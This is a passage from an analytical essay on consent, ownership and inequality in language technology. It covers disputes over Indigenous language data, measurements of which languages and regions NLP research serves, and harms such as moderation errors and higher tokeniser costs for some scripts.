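Some of the models turn text into speech, which makes consent more personal because the synthetic voice is likely to resemble a particular person who agreed to read scripture aloud, perhaps as an act of faith. Meta trained a separate model for each language. Most recordings had a single reader, usually a man, and where a language had several recordings, the researchers picked one to avoid mixing voices.

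Four of the languages are Indigenous languages of Canada. In June 2026, the First Peoples' Cultural Council, the Endangered Languages Project and Aidan Pine objected in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* that Meta had released these models without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it had used. They also wrote that Meta's scraping appeared to break Faith Comes By Hearing's terms of use. The council is a public body that supports First Nations languages in British Columbia, and Pine is a researcher at Canada's National Research Council. Junker and Mahelona contributed to the paper, so it is not independent of the Algonquian and Māori complaints.

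The paper adds that Meta consulted no Indigenous communities or speakers before it built the models. Meta's researchers did consult Christian ethicists, according to the earlier version of their paper, *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023). The ethicists concluded that most Christians would not consider the New Testament too sacred for machine learning. This addresses an objection that believers might raise, but the readers and their communities might have had different ones.

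Junker complained in 2024 that Meta did not test the voices with speakers. Pratap and colleagues asked human raters how natural the voices sounded, but except for English, the raters did not have to know the language, because speakers of so many languages were hard to find. To check the words, the researchers ran the synthetic speech through a speech recogniser. For 945 of the 1,107 voices, its transcripts averaged no more than one character error in twenty. But the recogniser was trained on the same Bible recordings, so it could not show whether a Cree speaker would find the voice odd or wrong in everyday use.

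Junker also suspected that Meta had mined her project's sound files or would do so. The paper does not support this, since it identifies Bible recordings as the source of the voices.

A project like this raises the question of permission from three parties: the publisher that holds the rights, the person who read the text, and the community whose language it is. Recent projects have mostly improved on the publisher's permission. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026) describes a collection of scripture recordings whose makers checked, for each language, that the publisher's licence allowed reuse. Meta went somewhat further with its 2025 system for more than 1,600 languages. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes how the system combines public data with new recordings from what Meta calls "compensated local partnerships". Paying for new recordings does not help the speakers whose voices Meta had already used.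 The paper acknowledges the debate over consent and payment, and includes a request from Meta's partners that large companies reinvest in language data as well as draw on it.

### Who can give permission?

In some disputes, the outsider had permission, and the argument was about whether the person or body that gave it had the right to do so. One of the earliest such disputes over software concerned Microsoft's 2003 agreement with the Chilean government to produce a version of Windows in Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche.

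In August 2005, while the work was under way, a group of Mapuche traditional authorities wrote to Bill Gates. Their *Mapuche letter to Bill Gates (Microsoft)* (2005) acknowledges good will behind the agreement but objects that nobody consulted the Mapuche, whom it calls the only holders of rights in their cultural heritage. The signatories accused the state and its partners of "intellectual piracy". They also objected to the Azümchefe alphabet and predicted that the software would mainly benefit people who already had computers, while Chilean schools still did not teach Mapuche children properly in their own language.

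Mapuche people also took part on the government's side. Zapata (2006), in *Microsoft y Google tras un mercado originario*, reports that Microsoft promised a large team of linguists, Mapuche speakers and native transcribers to translate 150,000 terms. The council of Chile's Indigenous development agency had adopted the alphabet in 2003, and José Calfuqueo, an official of the agency, thought the software would help revive the language. Desiderio Catriquir, a researcher at the Catholic University of Temuco, called the agency's choice of alphabet hasty and said it misrepresented the sounds of the language. Supporters of rival alphabets had been arguing about this before Microsoft became involved.

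Microsoft launched the software in October 2006, and Mapuche leaders went to court. *Chilean Mapuches in language row with Microsoft* (Long, 2006) puts the number of speakers at about 400,000 and reports that the company declined to comment. According to Neowin's *Chilean tribe take on Microsoft over translation*, a judge in Temuco sent the case to Santiago, where another judge was to decide within two weeks whether Microsoft had a case to answer. No ruling against the company appears to have followed. Many Chileans thought it absurd to claim ownership of a language, but the idea is less strange to linguists who work with endangered languages. PARADISEC, an archive of recordings from the Pacific region, quotes an Australian archive's explanation that many speakers regard their language as intellectual property inherited from their ancestors and want outsiders to consult them before using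 it in public.

The accusation of taking is fairly weak in the Mapuche case, since Microsoft made a translation with speakers' help and did not take an archive. The complaint about exclusion is stronger, because the Chilean state chose the partners and the alphabet despite its long conflict with the Mapuche over land. The traditional authorities had no part in the decision, though they did not speak for every Mapuche person either.

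A dispute at Standing Rock, a Sioux reservation on the border of North and South Dakota, concerned the copyright to Lakota language materials. From 2005 the Lakota Language Consortium, a non-profit organisation, worked with Lakota elders on a dictionary and teaching materials. According to Newser's *Language Preservationist Banished by Sioux Elders*, a summary of an NBC News investigation, the elders were paid and agreed to give the consortium exclusive rights to publish their contributions. People were pleased with the finished materials but unhappy to discover that the consortium held the copyright. Native America Calling's *Losing control of language revitalization* (2022) explains that tribal members who had spent years recording elders and translating books would have to buy the results.

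Ray Taken Alive, a Lakota teacher, learned how much the consortium controlled when it refused him access to recordings of his late grandmother, who had supported its work. *Lakota elders helped a white man preserve their language* (Brewer, 2022) describes his two-year campaign for the tribal council to banish the consortium, which the council did in 2022. The consortium had also accused him of infringing its copyright. He won in court in 2023, according to Censored News (2023), a blog that openly supports him.

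Schafer reports in *Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota language materials* that the council later resolved to sue for the recordings of its citizens and anything derived from them. The consortium's own lawyers, mctlaw, say in *Lakota Language Consortium Asks Court to Throw Out Standing Rock Lawsuit* that it has asked the tribal court to dismiss the case. The consortium's executive director is now Sacheen Whitetail Cross, and its board chair is Tipiziwin Tolman, a Lakota language teacher from Standing Rock, so the dispute is no longer simply between a tribe and outsiders. Wilhelm Meya, the Austrian-born linguist who led the consortium for years, has rejected the idea that charging money makes the work colonial.

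Both sides have a claim to consent. An elder can sell her stories, and it would be patronising to say that she needs the council's approval. But she may not have understood that "exclusive rights" could keep a recording from her own grandson, and a language belongs to more people than the speaker being recorded. A law review article, *Speaking Authorship*, argues that the stakes are higher when a language has few speakers left, because their recordings may be all that later generations have. It also notes that outsiders have previously claimed sole copyright in materials made with Native speakers. In *Uŋktómi & the Copyrights of the Dakota/Lakota Language*, Taken Alive does not rule out commercial use, but he wants outside organisations that profit to pay royalties to elders and communities, and to have no power to pass the data on as they wish.

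Open licences cause a related problem for the Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and north-western Russia. A team at UiT, the university in Tromsø, has built Sámi language tools for some 20 years and released them under open licences. Moshagen, Antonsen and colleagues report in *Indigenous language technology in the age of machine learning* that translators, teachers and software companies use the tools widely, and they discuss the shortcomings of existing licences for software and data. In 2024 Linda Wiechetek, one of the team, and other colleagues complained that developers take Indigenous texts from the web without respecting copyright and feed them to models whose output the developers cannot read. Their complaint concerns a general practice and is less well documented than the Algonquian or Lakota disputes, but it shows that people who share their own tools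 openly can still object to the scraping of texts in their language.

### Which losses have happened

The best-documented losses are of access, money and trust. Taken Alive could not get his grandmother's recordings. An Indigenous institution paid heavily for a worse copy of its own stories. The Algonquian group turned away honest researchers because others had been dishonest. None of these losses required a large language model, and ordinary copyright and contract disputes caused some of the worst damage.

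The communities also had weak remedies. Michael Running Wolf, a Native American AI ethicist, told Chandran that federally recognised tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations but not beyond them. He added that companies that collect a community's data have no legal duty to pay for it or let the community see it. The Algonquian editors could only write a letter, and nobody in these cases is known to have got a trained model withdrawn.

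There is much less evidence that companies made money from the data. OpenAI and Meta released these speech models for anyone to download, and nobody has shown what Māori or Cree recordings added to either company's income. For Whisper, the direct contribution was probably small because these recordings were a small share of the audio. The companies may still gain in reputation, or use the same data in later products.

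Damage to the languages themselves is mostly a fear so far, though Junker gives an example of how it could happen. Staff at a social service in Quebec's prisons had been using her project's script converter to prepare messages for Cree and Naskapi prisoners. They mistook it for a translator, so the messages were in French written in Cree characters. If such a text went online, a crawler could easily collect it as Cree, and the next model would learn from it. The mistake would be harder to catch in a language with few fluent speakers.

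The First Peoples' Cultural Council and its co-authors cite two cases of bad text reaching the public. Sellers on Amazon offered vocabulary books for Indigenous languages that were full of false information and credited to nonexistent authors. In Alaska, the federal emergency agency sent storm survivors unintelligible information that was supposed to be in their own languages. The council's paper says people believe AI translated it, but linguists traced some of the wording to a collection of Siberian Yupik texts from the 1940s, which suggests somebody copied phrases from a book. The Amazon books are better evidence of how AI can harm a small language, but they don't show that anyone took data without permission to make them.

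The same paper reports that communities fear imitations of their members' voices, especially the voices of people who have died, but it gives no example of this happening. However, anyone can already use Meta's models to generate sentences that the person who read aloud for the recordings never said, in a voice that probably resembles theirs.

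## What do measurements of the field show?

Researchers have counted papers, datasets and models, and worked out where their makers are based and which languages they cover. These counts show patterns across the field, whereas disputes like those over Whisper and the Lakota recordings cannot show how common such arrangements are. The counts do not record consent or pay, so they are better evidence about exclusion than about extraction.

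*A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (Held, Harris and colleagues, 2023) is the most ambitious attempt to connect such counts with colonial history. It starts with about 58,000 papers, dated up to September 2022, from the ACL Anthology, an online archive of the field's main conferences and journals.

### Where the papers come from

Held and colleagues used a collection that did not index authors' institutions, so they extracted the text of each PDF and applied a list of rules to assign countries, starting with the most reliable. If an author's email address ended in a national code such as .cn, they assigned that country. Otherwise they looked for a country's name, then a postcode with a matching city, then a university's email domain, and finally a university's name, allowing one wrong character. These rules show where authors work rather than where they come from, so a Kenyan doctoral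 student in Atlanta counts as American.

Over seven decades, institutions in Western Europe and Britain's former settler colonies, such as the United States and Australia, always published more than 60% of the papers. Interest in other languages sometimes followed geopolitics. Research on Soviet languages surged between 1960 and 1980, and research on Middle Eastern languages surged between 2000 and 2010, but the number of authors based in those regions did not rise to match.

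Held and colleagues also claim that inequality grows as work moves from raw data towards finished products. They argue that each stage inherits the gaps of the one before. A researcher can test a new method on an existing English dataset, but might have to build a dataset first to test it in Quechua, so even people who would rather work on Quechua have a reason to choose English. To measure this, they used the distribution of internet users for raw data and samples of recent papers for the later stages, checking 30 papers from each group by hand.

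| Stage | What they counted | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Internet users | 80.5% live outside Europe and Britain's former settler colonies |
| Annotation | 2,447 papers from LREC, a conference on language resources | 60.3% come from Europe |
| Modelling | 4,940 papers with "our model", "our method" or "our algorithm" in the abstract | 29.4% come from China, 0.33% from South America and 0.28% from Africa |
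| Deployment | 97 papers from industry tracks and workshops on NLP in practice | None come from South America, Sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East or North Africa |
| Hardware | 2,663 papers that mention Nvidia or its graphics chips | More than half come from China and the United States |

Africa and South America have 16.4% of the world's internet users but produced about 0.6% of the modelling papers. Errors in reading email addresses could not account for a gap of that size, so their low participation is beyond reasonable doubt.

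The evidence that participation shrinks from stage to stage is much weaker. The European Language Resources Association runs LREC and has usually held it in Europe, so the 60.3% partly reflects who could easily get there. China's share rises by 25.9 percentage points between annotation and modelling, but some of that may come from switching from a European conference to a wider set of venues. Africa's share falls from 0.54% to 0.28%, but the second sample is twice as large as the first, and the number of papers barely changes, from about 13 to about 14. South America's fall is more convincing, from about 52 papers to about 16.

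The absence of deployment papers from whole regions adds almost no evidence, because the sample is so small. If Africa's share had stayed at 0.28%, the expected number of African papers in a sample of 97 would be about 0.27. Held and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and note that companies in poorer regions may have little reason to publish at these venues. The concentration of hardware papers in China and the United States is mostly due to how much the two countries publish. A paper that mentions these chips is only 22.7% more likely than a random paper to come from one of them.

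Few other figures exist to check these against. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) reports that the ACL's latest membership statistics are from 2017. In those statistics, 55% of members were in the Americas and 19% were in a single region covering Europe, Africa and the Middle East, so we can't tell how many were in Africa.

### More languages without more equality

To find out which languages the papers studied, Held and colleagues searched the text for language names. A search alone would count a paper that cites "Serrano and Smith" as a paper on Serrano, an Indigenous language of California, and a paper that says "unlike English" as a paper on English. So they also gave the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo up to five matching sentences from each paper and asked it which languages the paper was mainly about. They kept a language only if both the search and the model identified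 it. The method still undercounts English, because many papers on English never name it.

A field can become more diverse without becoming more equal, so summarising the result takes some care. Held and colleagues used three measures, and *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) found that NLP researchers use one name for different measures and different names for the same measure.

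Suppose a share pᵢ of the papers is about language i. Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, is 0 when every paper is about the same language, and it rises when papers cover more languages or spread more evenly across them. With n languages, its maximum is ln n, reached when each language has the same number of papers. Shannon equitability is H divided by ln n, so it runs from 0 to 1 (perfect equality).

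The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, works in the opposite direction. It is the average difference between the paper counts of two languages, taken over all pairs (including each language paired with itself), divided by twice the average count. It is 0 when all languages have the same number of papers and approaches 1 when one language out of many has all the papers.

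Take a field with 100 papers on four languages, then add four languages with one paper each:

| | Four languages | Eight languages |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per language | 90, 5, 3, 2 | 90, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Entropy | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Equitability | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The number of languages doubles from four to eight, and entropy rises by almost half. But equitability falls slightly and the Gini coefficient rises, because the four added languages have so few papers. Part of the rise in the Gini coefficient is automatic, since its maximum is 0.75 for four languages and 0.875 for eight.

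The field's history resembles this example. Held and colleagues found that entropy rose as the number of papers grew enormously, but that equitability had not significantly increased since the first ACL proceedings. The Gini coefficient always stayed in the range that the International Labour Organization labels extreme inequality for incomes.

That label needs a caveat, because each income belongs to one person or household, but a language can have five speakers or a billion. We shouldn't expect Mandarin and a language with 300 speakers to have the same number of papers. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) make the choice of weights explicit in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*. They weight each language by its number of speakers raised to a power τ, so that every speaker counts equally when τ is 1 and every language counts equally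 when τ is 0. They then multiply each weight by how well a technology works in that language, relative to the best possible performance, and add up the results to get a global score between 0 and 1.

The choice of τ changes which languages should take priority. With τ at 1, the biggest gains come from improving technology for Mandarin and Hindi, which is already decent. As τ falls towards 0, priority shifts to small languages such as Warlpiri in Australia, whose speakers may not want the technology. A high Gini coefficient therefore shows that research is concentrated, but not how much of that concentration is unfair.

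A count of languages can also make research look more diverse than it is, because the content in those languages often originates elsewhere. Held and colleagues examined XQuAD, a widely used reading comprehension test translated from English into several other languages. Its Hindi version, for example, includes questions about Super Bowl 50. Of the 47 Wikipedia articles behind the test, 13 are mainly about North America, 11 about Europe, and one each about Africa and Latin America.

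### English as the silent default

Older counts of the languages studied are dated but give a useful baseline. Emily Bender, a linguist who has long urged colleagues to name the languages they study, found that 63% of the papers at the ACL's 2008 conference studied English. Chinese and German tied for second at just under 4% each.

Schwartz repeated the exercise with 9,602 abstracts from leading ACL venues between 2013 and November 2021, checking every capitalised word by hand for language names. About 83% of the abstracts (7,995) named no language. Sixty-six mentioned Arabic, fewer than 20 mentioned any other African language, 11 mentioned an Indigenous language of North America, and none mentioned an Indigenous language of South America.

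Schwartz assumes that essentially all of the abstracts that name no language are about English. Most probably are, but an abstract for a 100-language translation system might not name any of them, and some papers may name their languages only in the body. The 83% is best read as a measure of the habit of treating English as not worth mentioning. The counts for Indigenous languages are more reliable, because researchers working on Yupik or Quechua have every reason to name the language in their abstracts.

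English still dominates in newer counts. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) excluded tests that were only in English, yet English was still the most common language, with nearly 1,000 appearances. *InclusionMed* (2026) surveyed 388 tests of medical AI released between May 2023 and September 2026 and found English in 87.89% of them.

### Speakers, web pages and models

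Papers are only one sign of attention, and several newer studies count data and models. Khanna and Li, who used Javanese and Icelandic to argue against the term "low-resource", compared the offline strength of 7,613 languages with their online presence. They scored offline strength, or "vitality", by combining the number of first-language speakers with a scale of how securely parents pass the language on. They scored online presence, or "digitality", by combining web pages, Wikipedia articles, entries in language archives, and datasets and models on Hugging Face.

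They sort the languages into four groups by offline strength and online presence. Strongholds (33%) score high on both, Fading Voices (36%) score low on both, and Digital Echoes (6%) have more presence online than strength offline. Invisible Giants (27%, about 2,000 languages) are strong offline but nearly absent online. These languages are concentrated in Africa, Asia, Oceania and Indigenous regions of the Americas, while even small European languages tend to do well online.

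The name "Invisible Giants" is misleading. Khanna and Li describe these as languages with millions of speakers, but only about 400 languages in the world have even one million, so most of the 2,000 must have fewer. The description can be true only of their combined speakers. The groups are also less precise than they look. Khanna and Li say they divided the languages at the median of each score, but the published shares put 60% of languages above the median for vitality, when at most half can be. They more likely used the averages, which appear as zero lines in their plots. The broad pattern probably still holds, but the figure of 2,000 depends on where the lines are drawn.

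*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026), the newest large measurement, counted the models on Hugging Face for 6,003 languages instead of using these categories. It used archived copies of the site from each December between 2020 and 2025. The Gini coefficient for models per language was 0.910. Counting only models made for a single language raised it to 0.966, which suggests that a few models said to handle hundreds of languages make coverage look better than it is.

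Among languages with at least one model, number of speakers explains only about 30% of the variation in how many models a language has. On average, a language with ten times as many speakers has about twice as many models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Several dead European languages, including Latin and Old English, have more models than their current usefulness would suggest. Klingon, invented for *Star Trek*, got a Microsoft translation system in 2013, before Somali, Cantonese or Igbo had any machine translation.

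Occhini and colleagues say the divide is widening exponentially. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages near the bottom, such as Kwangali in Namibia, gained about four. But the absolute gap would widen even if every language's total grew at the same rate, and the Gini coefficient would not change. Counting models on Hugging Face also measures effort, as Occhini and colleagues point out, and a model may not work well or be used by anyone.

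*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence on the trend in training data. It traced nearly 4,000 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024. By the end, these covered more than 600 languages and came from organisations in 67 countries, but the Gini coefficients for languages and countries stayed above 0.7, with no significant improvement since 2013. Organisations in Africa and South America supplied less than 0.2% of the content in any medium, while those in North America and Europe supplied 93% of the text. As in the worked example, but on a much larger scale, there were many newcomers and the proportions changed little. The study covers only public datasets, so it may not describe what companies use privately.

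Belay, Hussen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AfricaNLP*, searched for papers using the names of 517 African languages, screened the results with two language models, and confirmed 1,902 papers by hand. Publications rose sharply after 2019, when African researchers were organising their own networks. But most of the institutions with the highest paper counts are still outside Africa, and the main funders include the US National Science Foundation and Google, as well as South Africa's National Research Foundation.

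Researchers can also be credited as authors without having much control over the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 projects that evaluated AI in or for Africa and three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing and are credited as co-authors. The institutes leading the exercise ran those tasks and scored them with their own tools, which were among the least reliable in Kiswahili. A count of authors would include this as Kenyan participation, but Kenya had little control over how the test worked. The records do not show whether Kenya chose this arrangement.

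### Colonial history, money and China

These figures show that participation is very unequal. Held and colleagues also describe the inequality as running "along colonial boundaries", and Khanna and Li trace it to colonial hierarchies. But rich countries do more science of every kind, and many formerly colonised countries are poor, so differences in income could produce a similar pattern.

Blasi and colleagues found that the approximate GDP associated with a language's users predicted the number of papers on that language much better than the number of users did. The two predictors are closely related, which weakens the comparison, and neither measures colonial history. Still, the result is what one would expect if researchers follow funding and customers. Occhini and colleagues found that a combined measure of income, education and internet access predicted the number of models even after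 they accounted for existing language data.

Individual cases also suggest that money matters a great deal. Japan ruled Korea from 1910 to 1945 and pushed Korean out of the schools towards the end. South Korea is now rich, and Schwartz found 25 abstracts that mentioned Korean, compared with 23 for the whole Dravidian family, which includes Tamil and Telugu and has about three times as many speakers. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Arabic Natural Language Processing Research* (2026), Saudi Arabia has the most author affiliations, with 519, compared with 463 for the United States and 266 for Egypt, although Egypt has about three times Saudi Arabia's population. Those counts come from only 36% of the papers, but they show that speakers' own countries can lead research on their language when they have the money.

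The colonial account doesn't fit China well. Foreign powers seized ports and territory there but never ruled the whole country, and China now produces a large share of the field's work. *InclusionMed* attributes 37% of its medical tests to American institutions and 32% to Chinese ones. Yet only 69 of the 388 tests include Chinese, so at least 55 of the 124 tests from Chinese institutions don't. Researchers are strongly drawn to English even in a powerful country with its own language. Someone who emphasises coloniality could see this as a legacy of British and American power, and an economist could point out that an English test reaches more readers.

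China's success has not helped all of its languages either. Wu, the group of varieties that includes Shanghainese, has about 80 million speakers and 10 models on Hugging Face. Nigerian Pidgin, with about 85 million speakers, also has 10. Pidgin's low status has a lot to do with British rule and the English it left in Nigeria's schools, whereas Wu lost ground to Mandarin under Chinese governments.

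National income does not explain everything, however. About 14.7% of Nigeria's languages have at least one model, compared with 14% in the United States and 6.8% in Australia, two of the world's richest countries. Many of the Indigenous languages in those two countries have very few speakers left, largely because of colonial dispossession and schooling. But the small Sámi languages of Finland have far more models than their number of speakers would predict, even though the Sámi also lost land and went to schools that suppressed their languages. Occhini and colleagues credit the European Union's support for minority languages, which suggests that governments can repair some of the damage if they want to.

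The strongest single predictor of models in their analysis was whether a Bible exists in the language, ahead of the number of speakers. This variable cannot isolate the effect of colonial rule, because it covers Luther's German Bible and the Finnish Bible as well as the work of missionaries in Nigeria. A Bible translation also provides the kind of text that engineers need, as Meta's speech project showed.

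A proper test would compare languages that are similar in number of speakers, income, internet access and official status but differ in colonial history. Amharic and Hausa would be a reasonable pair, since Italy occupied Ethiopia for only five years and Britain ruled northern Nigeria for about sixty. If research attention depends on wealth and market size, matched languages should receive similar attention whatever their history, and attention should rise with incomes, as it has in China. If colonial history has a separate effect, the languages of former colonies should receive less attention even after their speakers' incomes catch up.

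If colonial rule made a country poorer or put English in its courts, then this design, by holding income and official status constant, removes some of colonial rule's damage from the result. Researchers would need to report the gap both with and without those adjustments. The gap without them would also include differences that existed before colonial rule, such as how many people could already read. Fukui's study of writing systems tried to separate direct from indirect effects, but nobody has yet done the same for researchers, datasets and funding.

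Colonial borders allow a cleaner comparison where they divide speakers of one language, as the border between Nigeria and Niger divides Hausa speakers. British officials used Hausa in local government and supported a Hausa newspaper, while the French administration in Niger insisted on French. Researchers could compare towns close to the border on each side, where language, religion and farming are much the same, by measuring how much Hausa people write online and how many go on to work in language technology. Because Nigeria and Niger have also followed different policies since 1960, the comparison would need evidence from before independence, such as how many Hausa books and newspapers circulated in each town.

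## What harms reach speakers and data workers?

Taking data can harm speakers and workers, and so can a shortage of it. Production harm, which occurs while a system is being built, usually comes from taking data, as when a worker reads descriptions of child abuse for two dollars an hour. Output harm, which results from the finished system's outputs or decisions, more often comes from having too little data, as when a filter misses a threat in Amharic because its developers had few examples. Surveillance is an exception, an output harm that gets worse with more data. Critics often trace all these harms to colonialism, and they may be right, but a ban on scraping would not improve the Amharic filter and could easily make it worse.

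### Missed threats and wrongful removals

Social media platforms use software to score how likely each post is to break a rule. They remove posts with high scores and send doubtful ones to human moderators. The software can miss a threat or remove a harmless post. A platform can reduce one kind of error by moving the cut-off score, but this increases the other. To reduce both, it needs software that works better in the language of the post.

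For *Think Outside the Data* (2025), Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 people who build language tools or detect harmful content, most of them specialists in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. The interviewees described faults at every stage of this work. During the violence around Kenya's 2007 election, people spread hatred with the Swahili word *madoadoa* ("spots"). By 2022 they had switched to a phrase from a popular song, which a list of older slurs would miss. Software that trims words to their roots turns a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, into the word for "sprout". One company gave Kenyan moderators posts in Swahili dialects they did not understand.

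Errors in the other direction have similar causes. A Meta employee explained that models trained on Western news learn to associate "Allahu Akbar" with terrorism, although people say it in ordinary moments of joy and grief.

Fifteen of the 22 were native speakers of one of the four languages, and several had worked on safety at large platforms, so they are well placed to explain why errors happen. They could not say how often errors happen, and Shahid and colleagues did not measure error rates. A 2022 review that Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR gives a rare comparison of errors between languages. It found that during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. A tool can therefore also hurt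 a language's speakers if it is poor or the platform applies it aggressively.

The most serious allegation concerns Ethiopia, where Facebook posts in 2021 identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, as Tigrayan and linked him to the party then at war with the government. Three weeks after the first post, men followed him home from his university and shot him dead. His son and two other petitioners sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022, alleging that its algorithms had amplified hateful content. The High Court accepted the case because Facebook's moderators worked in Nairobi, and Gathimba (2026), in the opinion piece *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, reports that it scheduled a hearing on new evidence for 12 November 2026. Gathimba also says that Facebook preferred milder measures to removing posts because it wanted to protect its engagement figures. If so,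 better Amharic software would have solved only part of the problem.

Funding is also part of the problem. Shahid and colleagues cite a 2021 report that Meta spent 87% of its misinformation budget on the United States, which had about 10% of its users. Meta objected at the time that the figure left out its third-party fact-checkers, most of whom worked outside the United States.

Extraction and scarcity of language data can be the same problem. Tamil has about 80 million speakers, who write a great deal online, but the platforms hold their posts. A TikTok employee told Shahid and colleagues that companies became reluctant to share data after ChatGPT appeared, because they were competing to build their own models. Meta shut CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to search public posts, and TikTok limited research access to the United States and Europe. A researcher in Chennai may therefore be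 short of Tamil posts that a company in California has in abundance. Sharing the data would help with both extraction and scarcity, although the people who wrote the posts might object to that too.

The gap is smaller for chatbots. In a 2025 joint test covering ten languages, government AI safety institutes found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English.

### What a sentence costs

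A tokeniser is software that cuts text into tokens. To build its vocabulary, developers start with single bytes, merge the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a new token, and repeat this until they have perhaps 100,000 or 200,000 tokens. Common English words soon become single tokens because English makes up so much of the sample. An Odia letter is three bytes long, so it can become three tokens if those bytes are never merged. Companies often charge by the token, which can make Odia text more expensive to process.

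In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's service in 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more for worse results. In *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias*, Teklehaymanot and Nejdl (2025) ran 1,012 sentences, translated into some 200 languages, through GPT-4's tokeniser. The average sentence took about 50 tokens in Latin-script languages and 357 in the Myanmar script, which Burmese uses.

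GPT-4's tokeniser is now old. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, compared it with newer ones, including the tokeniser that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and kept for GPT-5, and several from the Indian company Sarvam. They used 2,009 sentences that translators had matched with English. The table gives the number of tokens each language needs for every English token:

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam-30B |
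|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 1.39 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki script) | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

With GPT-4o's tokeniser, the average sentence in the test takes 26 tokens in English, about 47 in Marathi and about 131 in Odia. At GPT-4o's price of $10 per million output tokens, a thousand such sentences cost $0.26 in English, $0.47 in Marathi and $1.31 in Odia. The Odia sentences also take about five times as long to generate as the English ones. If a model has a limit of 128,000 tokens, the Odia text that fits within it is equivalent to only about 25,500 tokens of English.

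These sums are trivial for one person asking one question, and people who use free chatbots don't pay by the token. They matter to someone running a service. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer support bot handling 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost 56,640 rupees in English and 283,601 in Odia. But the choice of model matters more than the language. On Sarvam's 105B model, the Odia bot would cost about 5,100 rupees, less than a tenth of the English bot on GPT-4o. Arimbur and colleagues did not compare the quality of the answers, and they have a commercial interest in the subject because their company has built its own tokeniser.

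*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports that GPT-5's tokeniser uses a median of 1.88 times as many tokens per word for African languages as for English, and 7.36 times as many for Amharic. Somide treats this ratio as the relative cost of expressing the same meaning, which probably makes the Amharic figure too high. One Amharic word often expresses what takes several words in English, so an Amharic translation has fewer words. The same problem affects the figures for Zulu and Xhosa. Comparisons between tokenisers are more reliable because the words stay the same, and Amharic's ratio drops to 2.47 on Google's Gemma 4.

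People who cannot afford a commercial service may be worse off, because some free models that they can run on their own computers have less efficient tokenisers. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) reports that, in translations of 120 short programming lessons, Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o but about 4.5 times as many on two open models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B. Yoruba needed 2.37 times as many as English on GPT-4o, more than Bengali, although it uses Latin letters. This is probably because its accents and underdots cause words to be split into more tokens. The Yoruba figure is only a rough guide because those translations were done by machine.

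Higher token costs have little to do with extraction, since they come from a lack of text in the community's language in the sample developers used to build the tokeniser. A community that keeps all its writing away from developers will probably go on paying more. Building a tokeniser takes far less text than training a model, so a modest sample that the community agreed to license could be enough.

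### Stories about African and white characters

Models can portray a language's speakers badly even when they are trained on plenty of text in that language. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot two story openings, one in which a named character gets out of bed and one in which the character collects a matric certificate, South Africa's school-leaving qualification, and goes to share the news with the family. They used 12 names that suggest different races and genders, which produced 96 stories.

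Characters with Black African names tended to live in townships, struggle for money and draw strength from a relative's sacrifice. The fathers of Black male characters were often dead or gone. ChatGPT's character Mthokozisi Sithole, for example, straightens his sheets as his grandmother taught him and whispers encouragement to himself in Zulu. White male characters had plans, such as the timetable ChatGPT gave Schalk, which runs from calling his teachers to joining the engineering society.

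That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the two stories appear to come from different prompts. Mthokozisi is getting out of bed, while Schalk has just received his exam results, which invites talk of university. All three Afrikaans names in the study are men's, so comparing a Black woman with Schalk mixes race with gender. McKenna and Tshuma chose their examples by close reading and did not count how often each feature appeared. They call the findings suggestive. A firmer test would generate hundreds of stories from each prompt, changing only the name, and have readers score them with the names hidden.

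In their other test, which is easier to check, they asked the four chatbots four questions about economic development, such as how African countries can achieve it. When asked how the "developed" and "underdeveloped" worlds differ, none of the four mentioned the argument, associated with the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney, that colonial extraction produced underdevelopment. Only one of the 16 answers mentioned the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo, and only to note that people disagree about aid. A student who relied on these answers would learn the World Bank's view of Africa and very little about what African economists think.

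The likely cause is again a shortage, this time of African writing relative to foreign writing about Africa. Training on more African books would probably help, and African authors and publishers would have good reason to ask to be paid first.

### Bad text that comes back

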